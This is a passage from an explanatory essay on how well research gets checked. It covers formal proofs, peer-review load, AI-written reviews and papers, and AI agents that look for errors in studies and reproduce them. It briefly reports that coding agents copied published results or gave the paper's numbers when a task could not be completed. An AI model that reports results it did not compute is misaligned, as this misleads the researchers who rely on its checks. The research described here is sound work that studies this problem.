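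Formal proofs are now far too long for anyone to read. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in 2026 has 13 million lines. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports about 16 million lines for the Stacks Project, a standard reference work in algebraic geometry. Readers don't need to check the steps, but anyone reusing an intermediate result has to know what its definitions mean. A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found this in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

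The checking software can be wrong too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026), published by a security company, described a bug that let the proof checker Lean accept a proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the company could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the main problem about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days.

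The false proof used a Lean command called native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Relying on such a proof means trusting the compiler, the program that turns Lean code into machine instructions, as well as the kernel. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra one from native_decide, so a careful user could have seen that the proof required more trust than usual.

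Bugs in the kernel would be more worrying, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so users can run the same proof through several. This does not protect against a wrong definition, because every version would accept it.

A formal proof also needs upkeep. When the maintainers of a library change a definition, theorems that depend on it may still pass the kernel but mean something different. Guu's project had to connect two code collections that were written for different versions of Lean and represented the same algebraic object in different ways. The team updated one collection and then proved that the two representations matched. Guu worries that as more projects depend on each other, users who stay with an old version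 will miss later corrections, and those who upgrade will have to check again that the definitions still mean what they think. Guu concludes that users will have to trust expert maintainers to do this work, much as mathematicians have long trusted one another about proofs.

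## Does each paper get less scrutiny as output grows?

Outside the parts of mathematics that a computer can check, finding an error usually takes an expert's time. Scrutiny per paper is the number of hours that experts spend reviewing, reading and testing papers, divided by the number of papers published:

scrutiny per paper = number of experts × hours each expert spends ÷ number of papers

Suppose 1,000 experts each spend 100 hours a year on other people's work, and their field publishes 1,000 papers a year. The average paper gets 100 hours. If the field grows to 1,100 experts and 1,500 papers a year, and each expert still spends 100 hours, the average paper gets about 73 hours, or 27% less. To bring the average back to 100, each expert would have to spend about 136 hours a year.

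Nobody records all these hours, so researchers have instead counted papers, scientists and reviews. Scientists are the hardest of the three to count.

### Have papers outgrown researchers?

The main evidence that the number of papers is growing faster than the number of researchers comes from Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*. They found that the annual number of articles in journals indexed by both Scopus and the Web of Science rose 47%, from about 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. They give the growth rate as 5.6% a year, but a 47% rise over six years works out at 6.6%. They argue that the number of practising scientists grew little or not at all over the same period.

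No database lists every working scientist, so Hanson and colleagues used proxies for their number. The main one was the number of people completing a PhD each year in the OECD, a group of 37 mostly rich countries, up to 2020. They also used less consistent PhD figures for China and India, up to 2019, and UNESCO figures on researchers per million inhabitants, which they extended to 2022 with a straight line. The number of articles grew faster than any of these measures.

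The number of new PhDs is a poor guide to the number of researchers. A country that trains 8,000 researchers a year and loses 5,000 to retirement and other jobs gains 3,000 every year, even if the number of new PhDs never changes. The UNESCO figures avoid this problem, but a straight line through past data cannot show whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

Older figures suggest that the number of researchers can keep pace with the number of papers. *The Memory of Science* (2016) estimates that the research population grew 4% to 6% a year from 1997 to 2012, and attributes most of the 4% annual growth in publications to that increase. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that authors in that field increased faster than publications from 1990 to 2012. The table shows how the answer for 2016 to 2022 varies with growth in the number of researchers,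 assuming that articles rose by 47% and hours per researcher stayed the same.

| Growth in researchers per year | Total growth over six years | Fall in scrutiny per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32% |
| 1.6% | 10% | 25% |
| 4% | 27% | 14% |
| 6% | 42% | 3% |

Scrutiny falls in every row, but a 3% fall would hardly matter. The UNESCO figures make the last row unlikely, and the steady supply of new PhDs makes the first unlikely too.

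Some evidence also suggests that individual researchers are not producing more. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, followed more than 200,000 researchers at Western institutions through their first ten years of publishing, in five fields of science, engineering and health. Recent cohorts have their names on more papers than earlier ones, but they also work in larger teams. If 100 researchers write 100 papers a year, the average researcher is named on two papers when each has two authors and on four when each has four, but there are still only 100 papers to check. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher was stable or falling in all five fields.

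If that were true of all researchers, the number of papers could not have grown faster than the number of researchers. But Leibel's main analysis covers people who began publishing between 1996 and 2015 and were still publishing ten years later, and it leaves out Asia, where output has grown strongly. The result is better evidence against the idea that young Western scientists are flooding the journals than against Hanson and colleagues' global comparison.

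The growth in articles was also uneven across publishers. MDPI, which charges authors a fee for each article, accounted for about 27% of the increase, and Frontiers, which has a similar business model, for another 11%. Both publish most of their articles in special issues, collections for which journals invite submissions and often use guest editors. In 2022 MDPI took an average of 37 days from submission to acceptance and Frontiers 72, while most of the other publishers that Hanson and colleagues examined took more than 130.

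A manuscript spends most of the time between submission and acceptance waiting, so a short turnaround does not prove that reviewers spent less time on it. But it leaves little room for them to ask for more evidence. Hanson and colleagues note that extra experiments might take a few weeks with fruit flies and months with mice, so one would expect acceptance times to vary a lot between papers, yet MDPI's have become increasingly uniform.

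Growth has continued since 2022. Report Earth's *How ‘mega-science’ helps explain the plight of science communicators right now* gives just over 3.5 million science and engineering publications in Scopus for 2024, roughly 250,000 (just under 8%) more than in 2023. The total is not comparable with Hanson and colleagues' 2.82 million, which excludes journals not indexed in the Web of Science, but the yearly growth rate is at least as high as theirs.

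### Who does the reviewing?

Researchers have measured peer review better than any other part of scrutiny. In *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016) estimated that the 1.1 million biomedical articles published in 2015 required about 9.0 million reviews and 63.4 million hours, or about eight reviews and 58 hours per article. The figures are so high because they include second rounds of review and reviews of rejected manuscripts, many of which authors then sent to other journals.

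They then compared the roughly 1.8 million reviewers needed with the number of people who could have done the work. There were 6.4 million potential reviewers if everyone who had co-authored a paper that year is counted, or 2.1 million if only first and last authors, who usually lead the research, are counted. Supply therefore exceeded demand by between 15% and 249%.

This estimate is the strongest evidence against a shortage of reviewers, but it counts everyone who could review, whether or not they are willing. It also depends on how many reviews each person can do, which Kovanis and colleagues took from a website where reviewers log their work. When they used the records of a single journal, *Nature Materials*, the strictest definition produced a large shortage, though they consider that case extreme. The estimate is also for 2015, before the growth that Hanson and colleagues measured.

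Reviewing is also very unevenly shared. Kovanis and colleagues estimate that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. At least 70% of researchers spent 1% or less of their research time on reviewing, while the busiest 5% of active reviewers spent 13% or more. *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities* (Petchey, Fox and Haddon, 2014) compared the number of reviews researchers wrote for four ecology journals with the number their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, 20% to 52% of researchers wrote fewer than half as many reviews as they used.

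So hours per expert could rise a good deal if more people took part, and the fall in the worked example is not inevitable. But it is hard to get the right people to agree. In *Peer Review at Capacity*, Moreno (2026), editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Complex Networks*, writes that he needs more and more invitations to get one suitable report and relies repeatedly on a few dependable colleagues, who respond less often as invitations pile up. This is one editor's experience, and he gives no refusal rates. He also stresses a problem that refusal rates would miss: when an editor settles for an available reviewer instead of the best one, the report may dwell on presentation and overlook a bad assumption.

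### Reviewing at machine-learning conferences

Submissions to machine-learning conferences have grown much faster than in science as a whole, but at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) the number of reviews has kept pace. ICLR received 7,243 submissions in 2024 and about 28,000 reviews of them, or 3.9 per submission. For 2026, it reports 19,525 valid submissions, 2.7 times as many, and 76,139 reviews, which is again 3.9 per submission.

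The organisers managed this with 18,054 reviewers, who wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each. Kovanis and colleagues report that a review typically takes four to five hours, which implies 17 to 21 hours of work per reviewer. But a field cannot train 2.7 times as many experts in two years, so many of the additional reviewers were probably less experienced, which a count of reviews does not show.

Nor does it show whether a person wrote the review. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his submission to the ICLR conference, and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, then analysed the conference's reviews. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that 21% of them appeared to be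 entirely AI-generated.

If those reviews contained no human judgement, each submission received about 3.1 human reviews instead of 3.9. False alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%. Pangram ran its software on human reviews from 2022 and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated, although the company was testing its own product. The true number of human reviews may be higher than 3.1, because a reviewer can read a paper, form a view and have a chatbot write it up.

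ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, which reviews both had flagged. It penalised reviewers only after the area chairs had judged those reviews to be poor. Invented references took more expert time, because the software that flagged suspicious ones raised so many false alarms that ICLR had at least three people look at a paper before rejecting it.

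AI-written submissions also add to the load. At NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) to a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, got the highest possible score from Pangram's AI detector. That score means the detector found signs of AI in every part of the text, not that AI wrote all of it. In an earlier application of the detector, only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 scored as AI-generated, so the rate probably depends a lot on the kind of paper and on whether reviewers have already filtered the submissions.

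### Have language models raised output?

Large language models could lower scrutiny per paper by helping each researcher write more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to detect AI-assisted abstracts among 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024. They treated authors as adopters from their first detected abstract. Adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors with no detected abstract.

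Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can produce an apparent increase in output when nothing has changed. Suppose an author posts an average of two papers a month, and the detector flags 15% of papers at random. By definition, the month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to have none flagged, so this month averages only 1.7 papers. Later months average two, so the author's output appears to rise by 18%.

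They then repeated the analysis with flags unrelated to AI. In their reconstruction of the arXiv result, the original detector gave a rise of about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and flagging papers at random gave about 35%. Running the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT gave about 12%.

Replying in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias is real but argue that it is too small to explain the whole increase. The critics' random flags often marked more papers than the detector did, which enlarges the bias. With random flags set to the detector's own rate, estimates based on the detector still put output 13% to 20% higher, depending on how strict it was. Comparing adopters with a group that included future adopters gave an increase of 7%, which they regard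 as a lower bound. They do not claim that AI caused any of these increases, since researchers who adopt it may have been about to write more anyway.

The original 36% is therefore probably too high for arXiv. A range of 7% to 25% fits the later analyses better, though the 25% comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. If half of all researchers wrote 15% more, total output would rise by 7.5%, about one extra year of growth at the recent rate. That would be a modest effect, but the researchers studied were using models from 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

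Paper counts suggest that the larger effects are recent. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued after 2022. The number of papers did grow faster in computer science and physics. In mathematics the speed-up was marginal outside Asia, and a jump in biomedicine in 2023 looked like a recovery from the pandemic.

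In 2026, however, mathematics submissions rose by about 34% from the previous year, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). Single-author papers rose by 55%, from 8,450 to 13,070. The number of highly productive authors with no recorded activity in the two preceding periods roughly tripled, from 90 to 267. If the number of readers stayed the same, a one-third rise in papers would cut scrutiny per paper by a quarter. The new authors may also be less likely than established mathematicians to review for others, though nobody has measured this. The timing fits the spread of AI tools that can write proofs, but the counts do not measure how many of these papers AI helped to write.

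Language models may also increase the time needed to review each paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, while among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be accepted. Reviewers can no longer use careful prose as a rough sign of careful work, so they must read further into a weak paper before they can tell that it is weak.

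### Which papers do readers look at?

Attention after publication is spread even more unevenly than reviewing is. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations were distributed among the papers in each subject every year, and how much the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changed over time. They argue that when a field publishes many papers a year, the same papers remain the most cited, and new ones struggle to get published, read and cited unless they refer to widely cited work.

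This is compatible with the falling proportion of papers that are never cited, because a new paper can pick up one or two citations from longer reference lists while famous papers take a larger share of all citations.

Scrutiny of ordinary papers would fall further if expert attention also became more concentrated on the top papers. In the worked example, suppose that the top tenth of papers receive half of all expert hours. The other 900 papers get about 56 hours each at the start. If the top tenth still receive half after the growth, the others get 41 hours each, a fall of 27%, the same as the average. If the top tenth's share rises to 60%, the others get 33 hours each, a fall of 41%.

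Field size may not cause the concentration. Fields grow as they age, and an older field has had more time to settle on a set of standard works, which might then attract more researchers. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot rule out this explanation. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on a new paper in a large field, because the paper gets little attention either way. It matters more for predicting the effect of a sudden increase in output.

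Growth may also make attention fade faster. If researchers read a fixed number of papers a year, chosen at random from everything published, the attention each paper receives halves whenever the literature doubles. Leibel cites a doubling time of about 17 years, much longer than the nine used earlier to estimate coverage. Real readers prefer recent papers, so attention fades faster than this. The calculation shows only that faster growth would speed up the fading even if nobody's reading habits changed. Several of the false theorems described earlier took more than 40 years to be discovered, and by then most readers have moved on to newer work.

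Search tools based on language models could spread attention more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues compared arXiv readers who arrived from Microsoft's Bing with those who arrived from Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, using records of 246 million views and downloads. After the change, Bing's users opened books 26% more often and read papers that were slightly newer and less cited. Renault and colleagues' criticism does not affect this comparison, because it does not depend on knowing when each author began using language models.

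But AI's effect on what authors cite is small. AI adopters cited papers that had about 2% fewer citations and were about four and a half months newer. This only slightly offsets the concentration of citations that Chu and Evans describe, and the shift towards newer papers leaves less attention for older ones.

### What might make up for the fall?

Longer author lists are the most obvious compensation for any loss of scrutiny. *The Memory of Science* reports that the number of authors per paper in the natural sciences has grown by about 4% a year for half a century, a roughly sevenfold increase. A paper with seven authors can have seven experts checking it before submission, and counts of reviews do not include that checking.

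Co-authors, though, like teams that replicate their own work, are less likely than outsiders to find certain errors. Large teams also leave fewer independent reviewers. If ten of the 50 experts in a speciality write a paper together, at most 40 remain to review it. Some authors on a long list may not have read the whole paper.

Preprints and online comment sites can make better use of the hours experts already spend reviewing. When a journal rejects a manuscript, its reviewers' reports are usually lost, and the next journal's reviewers start again. Moreno suggests letting reports follow a manuscript between journals, with the consent of authors and reviewers. Kovanis and colleagues estimate eight reviews per published article, so this could avoid a lot of repeated work. Public reviews, such as Corker's on PREreview, can also help readers directly. But comment sites don't give experts more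 time, and papers that few people read will attract few comments.

Finally, some of the new papers check earlier work. In a presentation of their work, *We've got issues*, Hanson and colleagues call the growth in publishing "mostly a good thing", partly because journals now print more replications, robustness checks and studies that combine earlier results. Papers that test earlier findings add to the total but also increase scrutiny of the older literature. In most fields, though, replications are still far too rare to offset much of a 47% increase.

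## Can automated checking raise the share of findings that are tested?

Scrutiny per paper falls because experts have limited time, but software can check as many papers as somebody will pay for. This is the strongest reason to worry less about the low rates of replication and use. If software can check a paper for a dollar or two, it may not matter that no researcher ever does.

Automated checking can raise the share of findings that are tested in ways that need no new data, but it mostly can't raise the share that are replicated. For the power-pose study, a program could look for numbers in the paper that contradict each other and, if it had the data, recompute the hormone results. It could not recruit another 42 people and measure their cortisol.

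### Reading papers for mistakes

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated totals or text that contradicts a table. A second copy removed flags that looked false and marked the mistakes that might change a paper's results or mislead a typical reader. Checking cost less than $0.50 per paper.

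The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and 4.7 per paper on average. To see how many flags were right, the researchers examined all 316 flags in a random sample of 60 papers that had at least one potentially serious flag. They confirmed 263 (83%) and rated 86 of those as substantive. The other confirmed mistakes were minor, such as a number of optimisation steps given as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

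Some of the substantive mistakes were severe. In one paper on control problems, an invalid step in a probability argument undermined three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper, on neural networks that process graphs, stated a false theorem, and a researcher checking the flag constructed a counterexample. Both papers had passed peer review at a leading conference.

The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, so they may have judged it too favorably. The 60 papers also had more serious problems than usual, because only papers with a serious flag could be selected. About 27% of all 2,500 papers had a serious flag.

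The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. But Bianchi and colleagues don't report the checker's accuracy by year, so some of the increase could be false alarms. The trend fits the idea that growing fields check each paper less carefully, though authors rushing more would produce the same pattern.

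Nobody knows how many real mistakes the checker misses. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If it also finds 60% of real mistakes, and 83% of its flags are right, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes. Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, since authors and reviewers have already overlooked them.

A paper can also be wrong without containing such mistakes, because invented data or a chance result may not contradict anything else in the paper.

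### Rerunning the analysis

An AI agent is a language model that can write and run programs by itself until it finishes a task. Several studies have tested whether agents can reproduce published results, with different amounts of help. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original data and code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave them the data and a description of the methods, but no code. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) supplied the data, the paper and the claim to test, and let the model make the remaining choices.

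| Study | Papers | What the agents had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang | 92 that use one statistical method (instrumental variables) | Data and code, where accessible | 87% reproduced |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 54 in four social sciences | Data and code | 78% fully reproduced by Anthropic's Claude Code, 36% by OpenAI's Codex |
| Kohler and colleagues | 48 in economics and political science | Data and a description of the methods | 75% to 91% of estimated effects had the original sign, depending on the agent |
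| Holtdirk and colleagues | 169 in the social and behavioural sciences | Data, paper and claim | 80% had the same conclusion, and 24% had almost the same effect size |

These rates measure the agents' skill and are weak evidence of how reliable the literature is, because the researchers mostly chose papers they knew to be reproducible. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Human checkers had already reproduced all 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used and 67 of the 92 that Xu and Yang used.

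When an agent fails on a paper known to work, it raises a false alarm. Claude Code got at least one answer wrong in 22% of such papers, and Codex did in 64%. A journal that rejected every paper on which Codex failed would therefore reject most of its sound papers.

The 75% in the table is also less impressive than it looks. About 68% of the effects in Kohler and colleagues' sample of papers were positive, so an agent that always guessed "positive" would have done nearly as well. The best agent's 91% is well above that baseline, and over 80% of its estimates fell within the original margin of error.

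Agents have improved quickly. In 2024 the best one solved 19% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test that covers computer science, social science and medicine. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) had agents judge the reproducibility of 112 social science papers. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that three earlier agents, which scored each paper from 1 to 4, were right for 11% to 21% of the papers and cost $1.20 to $2.03 per paper. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The best agent in Kohler and colleagues' study cost more than the others they tested, so the newer results may cost more than the older ones. Even at ten times the older prices, an agent would be far cheaper than the project in which 507 analysts spent several years reanalysing 100 studies.

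### Formal checking of a physics paper

A formal proof can check the theoretical argument in a paper about the physical world, but not whether a measurement was right. Such a check can catch errors like the false physics theorem described earlier. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) explains where the argument for that theorem fails.

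The 2006 paper studies a theory with two Higgs fields instead of the usual one. The theory is stable if its energy cannot fall without limit. For any configuration of the fields, the energy can be written as

energy = K × J₂ + K² × J₄

K is the overall size of the fields and is never negative. J₂ and J₄ depend only on how the fields are arranged, which physicists can picture as a direction. The 2006 argument checked one direction at a time:

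1. If J₄ is positive, the K² term wins when the fields are large, so the energy has a lowest value in that direction. When J₂ is negative, that value is −J₂²/(4J₄).
2. If J₄ is zero, the energy has a lowest value as long as J₂ is not negative.
3. If every direction passes one of these tests, the theory is stable.

The third step is false, because each direction can have a lowest energy while those lowest energies fall without limit from one direction to the next. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, the lowest energy in a direction at a small angle θ from a certain axis is −¼cot²(θ/2), which is about −33 at 10 degrees, −3,300 at 1 degree and −330,000 at 0.1 degrees. Exactly on the axis, J₂, J₄ and the energy are all zero. A proof checked in Lean confirms that this example meets the paper's condition and is unstable.

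The original team accepted the correction. In the current preprint of *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, Maniatis and colleagues thank Tooby-Smith and add the missing condition, which is that a single constant C must exist for which J₂² is at most C × J₄ in every direction where J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative. The energy in all these directions is then at least −C/4.

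Tooby-Smith had seen no sign in the literature that the theorem was wrong, probably because few users relied on the false part. The error affects only theories on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the J₄ term, for which the paper's conclusions hold.

Tooby-Smith points out that this was one of the first physics papers anyone had tried to formalise, and asks how many others would fail. The worry is reasonable, but one case can't establish a failure rate, and formalisations that reveal no errors attract less attention. The case also doesn't show that such checks take little effort, because he wrote the proof without extensive use of AI. The AI-produced proofs in pure mathematics suggest that the effort could fall. Other fields have further to go. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that researchers do not yet routinely formalise the objects of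 economic theory, such as equilibria and incentives.

### How much of the literature can each check reach?

Checks that only read a paper need just its text, but other checks need material that many papers don't provide. For reruns, the best evidence of how often papers provide it comes from SCORE's random sample of 600 social and behavioural science papers.

| Check | What it needs | Papers within reach | What it cannot detect |
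|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for mistakes | The text | Nearly all | Results that are consistent but false |
| Rerunning the authors' code | Data and code | At least 14% of the SCORE sample | Chance results, and most invented data |
| Rewriting the analysis | Data and a clear description of the methods | About 24% of the SCORE sample | Chance results, and most invented data |
| Formalising the argument | A theorem or derivation | Unmeasured, and few outside theoretical work | False assumptions about the world |
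| Replicating the study | New data | Limited by the cost of collecting data | Faults that the new study shares with the original |

Agents could therefore raise the proportion of social science papers that somebody has rerun from a very low base to perhaps a quarter. Better agents won't raise that limit, because it depends on what authors share. The proportion would be much higher where authors must share data and code, and in Xu and Yang's study the agents succeeded on every paper with accessible materials. In education, where hardly any SCORE papers had data available, agents would be able to rerun almost nothing.

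The gain is larger when measured in findings rather than papers. A replication team usually tests one claim per paper, but an agent that has set up the data can recompute all of the paper's results. The 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' sample had 222 tables containing 14,214 numbers, or nearly 300 per paper.

But reruns would miss most of the problems that new data reveal. Suppose agents checked 1,000 papers like those in SCORE. They could obtain or rebuild the data for about 300. If they did as well as SCORE's human analysts, they would fail to match the published numbers even approximately in about 80 of those, sometimes only because the code was missing. About 500 of the 1,000 would fail a replication with new data. Some of those 500 findings would still be true, but few of the false ones would be among the 80.

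Almost all the automated systems work on existing data. Kohler and colleagues list 11, including their own, and only one retrieves new data to test a paper's claim. Holtdirk and colleagues used replication data for some studies whose original data were unavailable, and their model recovered the original effects less often for those studies. People had already collected the replication data, so the model saved only the work of analysing them.

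Machine learning is a partial exception because its experiments are programs. An agent can rebuild a program and run it again to get new results without recruiting anyone, which is close to a direct replication. Alizadeh and colleagues cite PaperBench, a test based on papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, in which the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. Both figures predate the recent coding agents. Agents should be able to do the same kind of replication for computer simulations and for studies of public records that governments keep updating.

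### False alarms and the time to confirm them

A person has to decide whether each flag is right. Bianchi and colleagues found about 0.9 false flags per paper, and many had trivial causes. In one case, the software that converted papers to text dropped a square root, and in another it lost the indentation of an algorithm. In a third, the checker flagged a symbol that the authors had defined, because other papers use it differently.

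Checking all 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 at $0.50 each would cost under $10,000. If each submission had 5.2 flags, the 2025 average for published papers, reviewers would have about 100,000 flags to confirm. Nobody has reported how long it takes to confirm a flag. If it took 15 minutes, each of the 18,054 reviewers would spend about 1.4 hours on this, on top of the 17 to 21 hours estimated earlier. If it took an hour, each would spend about 5.6 extra hours. Serious flags could easily take that long, since showing that a theorem is false may require constructing a counterexample.

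Flags are also less reliable when the error is rare. The 83% accuracy partly reflects how common small mistakes are, because a checker that looks for something nearly every paper contains will often be right. Suppose a checker looks only for errors that overturn a paper's main conclusion, and 20 papers in 1,000 have one. If it finds 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 12 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and readers would soon learn to ignore it.

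When an automated rerun of a study's analysis gives a different result, the difference is usually real, but its cause is hard to establish. Kohler and colleagues had people audit a sample of the differences their system reported between its own analysis and the original. The auditors agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful. They confirmed only 33 of the system's 49 labels for who was at fault, and ten more were uncertain.

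In one of their examples, a dataset used the code 200 for the Democratic Party, but the paper did not mention this. One agent assumed the code was 100 and got different results from the published ones. The paper's finding could still be correct despite the poor documentation. By the system's own labels, gaps like this between papers and their code were the largest source of differences. A journal could use flagged differences to ask authors for clearer descriptions, but it would be wrong to treat them as evidence of error.

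Giving human checkers an AI assistant doesn't necessarily help them. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that assessed the reproducibility of social science papers. Teams with AI help did no better than teams without it and detected fewer major errors, perhaps because they trusted the AI's output too much. The reproduction rate for AI working autonomously was 37%, which the researchers think could still be useful for papers that no human would otherwise check. They tested general-purpose language models, and newer coding agents may do better.

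### When checker and author share blind spots

A second reader is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. A language model is therefore less useful for checking work that a similar model helped to produce, because the same training may lead both to accept the same bad argument. Bianchi and colleagues' checker has a similar problem, since it uses GPT-5 both to find mistakes and to filter out false alarms.

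Koren's experiment suggests that models can still catch some of each other's errors. He set Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to prove results in an open problem about grade inflation and told OpenAI's Codex to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims. In a separate run, a reviewing stage built on Claude alone rejected an entire part of Claude's work, so a checker that uses the same model can also find problems. But one person ran this experiment on one problem, and Koren says the results themselves remain unverified. He also reports that the most polished output had received the least checking.

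Koren finds it encouraging that two separate runs derived the same unexpected formula. Both runs relied on Claude, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two economists working independently. He also cites a test in which even the strongest model "proved" false theorems about 29% of the time. If two copies of such a model accept the same false theorem, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

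Automated checkers can also be biased towards the published result. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that agents could not complete because data or code was missing. Given only the replication files, Claude Code always reported correctly that the tasks could not be completed. When it could also read the published paper, it reported this only 63% of the time, and tended to give the paper's numbers instead. Kohler and colleagues saw agents copy published results in early versions of their system, so they removed every result from the material the agents could see.

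Holtdirk and colleagues' model may have had the same tendency, although they told it to compute its results from the data. Across 82 studies, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% and human analysts did so in 83%. The model's effect sizes were moderately correlated with the published ones (0.46), but hardly at all with the human analysts' (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues warn against reading the model's higher agreement as greater accuracy, because the human analysts were free to choose their own defensible analyses while the model had the paper to follow. The human analyses are more useful for judging whether a conclusion is fragile, since they disagreed with the original more than three times as often.

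Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign that the model was remembering published results from its training. Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the papers in their study from anonymised files, and it did no worse on papers published after its training data ended.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. A checker can work without seeing the published results, or a model from another developer can try to refute the claim. For theoretical arguments, a proof assistant is better than either because it checks the logic, not how plausible the argument looks.

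Widespread use of one checker would create another problem, because authors would run it before publishing, and readers who ran it again might find little. Suppose a draft has ten mistakes, and the authors fix the six that the checker finds. If the checker tends to miss the same mistakes each time, a reader who runs it on the published paper will probably find none of the remaining four. An independent checker with the same 60% success rate would find two or three of them.

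## Can downstream use be relied on to catch errors in AI-generated research?

AI systems can now produce results faster than people can review them. One proposal is to publish the results, let other researchers build on them, and count the errors that come to light. If few errors surface after some years, researchers could treat the rest of the work as mostly reliable. The argument for this is reasonable, since experts don't have time to check everything in advance, errors in unused results do little harm, and people who rely on a result have a reason to notice when it fails.

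That last step is the weak one, because the number of errors found depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how many errors there are.

### What a small number of discovered errors means

Suppose an AI system publishes 1,000 results and 20% of them are wrong. Suppose also that 5% of the results eventually face a test that could reveal an error, and that such a test exposes the error half the time.

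1. Of the 1,000 results, 200 are wrong.
2. Tests reach 5% of the wrong results, which is ten.
3. Half of those tests expose the error, so people find five.

The other 195 errors stay in the literature. Somebody who divides five by 1,000 will put the error rate at 0.5%, which is 40 times too low. The same count of five could come from a far more reliable system:

| Error rate | Share of results tested | Chance that a test exposes an error | Errors found | Errors left |
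|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 50% | 5 | 195 |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

An observer who knew that 50 results had been tested, and that tests miss half of all errors, could work out the 20% error rate. Five failures in 50 tests is 10%, and doubling that accounts for the missed errors. But hardly anyone records how many tests that could reveal an error take place, and the tested results may not be typical of the rest. The assumption that 5% of results are tested is also generous for most fields. If only 0.2% were ever tested, as the counts of direct replications suggest, the expected number of errors found would fall from five to 0.2.

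More errors are found over time, but slowly. If each error has a 1% chance of being found each year, about 10% (1 − 0.99^10) will be found within ten years, or 19 of the 200. Finding half would take 69 years. At 5% a year, about 40% would be found within ten years.

A supporter of the proposal could reply that people test the results that matter. Suppose later work relies on 100 of the 1,000 results, and all 50 tests go to those. If 20 of the 100 are wrong, the tests reach ten of them and expose five. That is a quarter of the errors that could do harm, much better than 2.5%, but 15 wrong results are still in use. This example also assumes that testers know in advance which results others will rely on.

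### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

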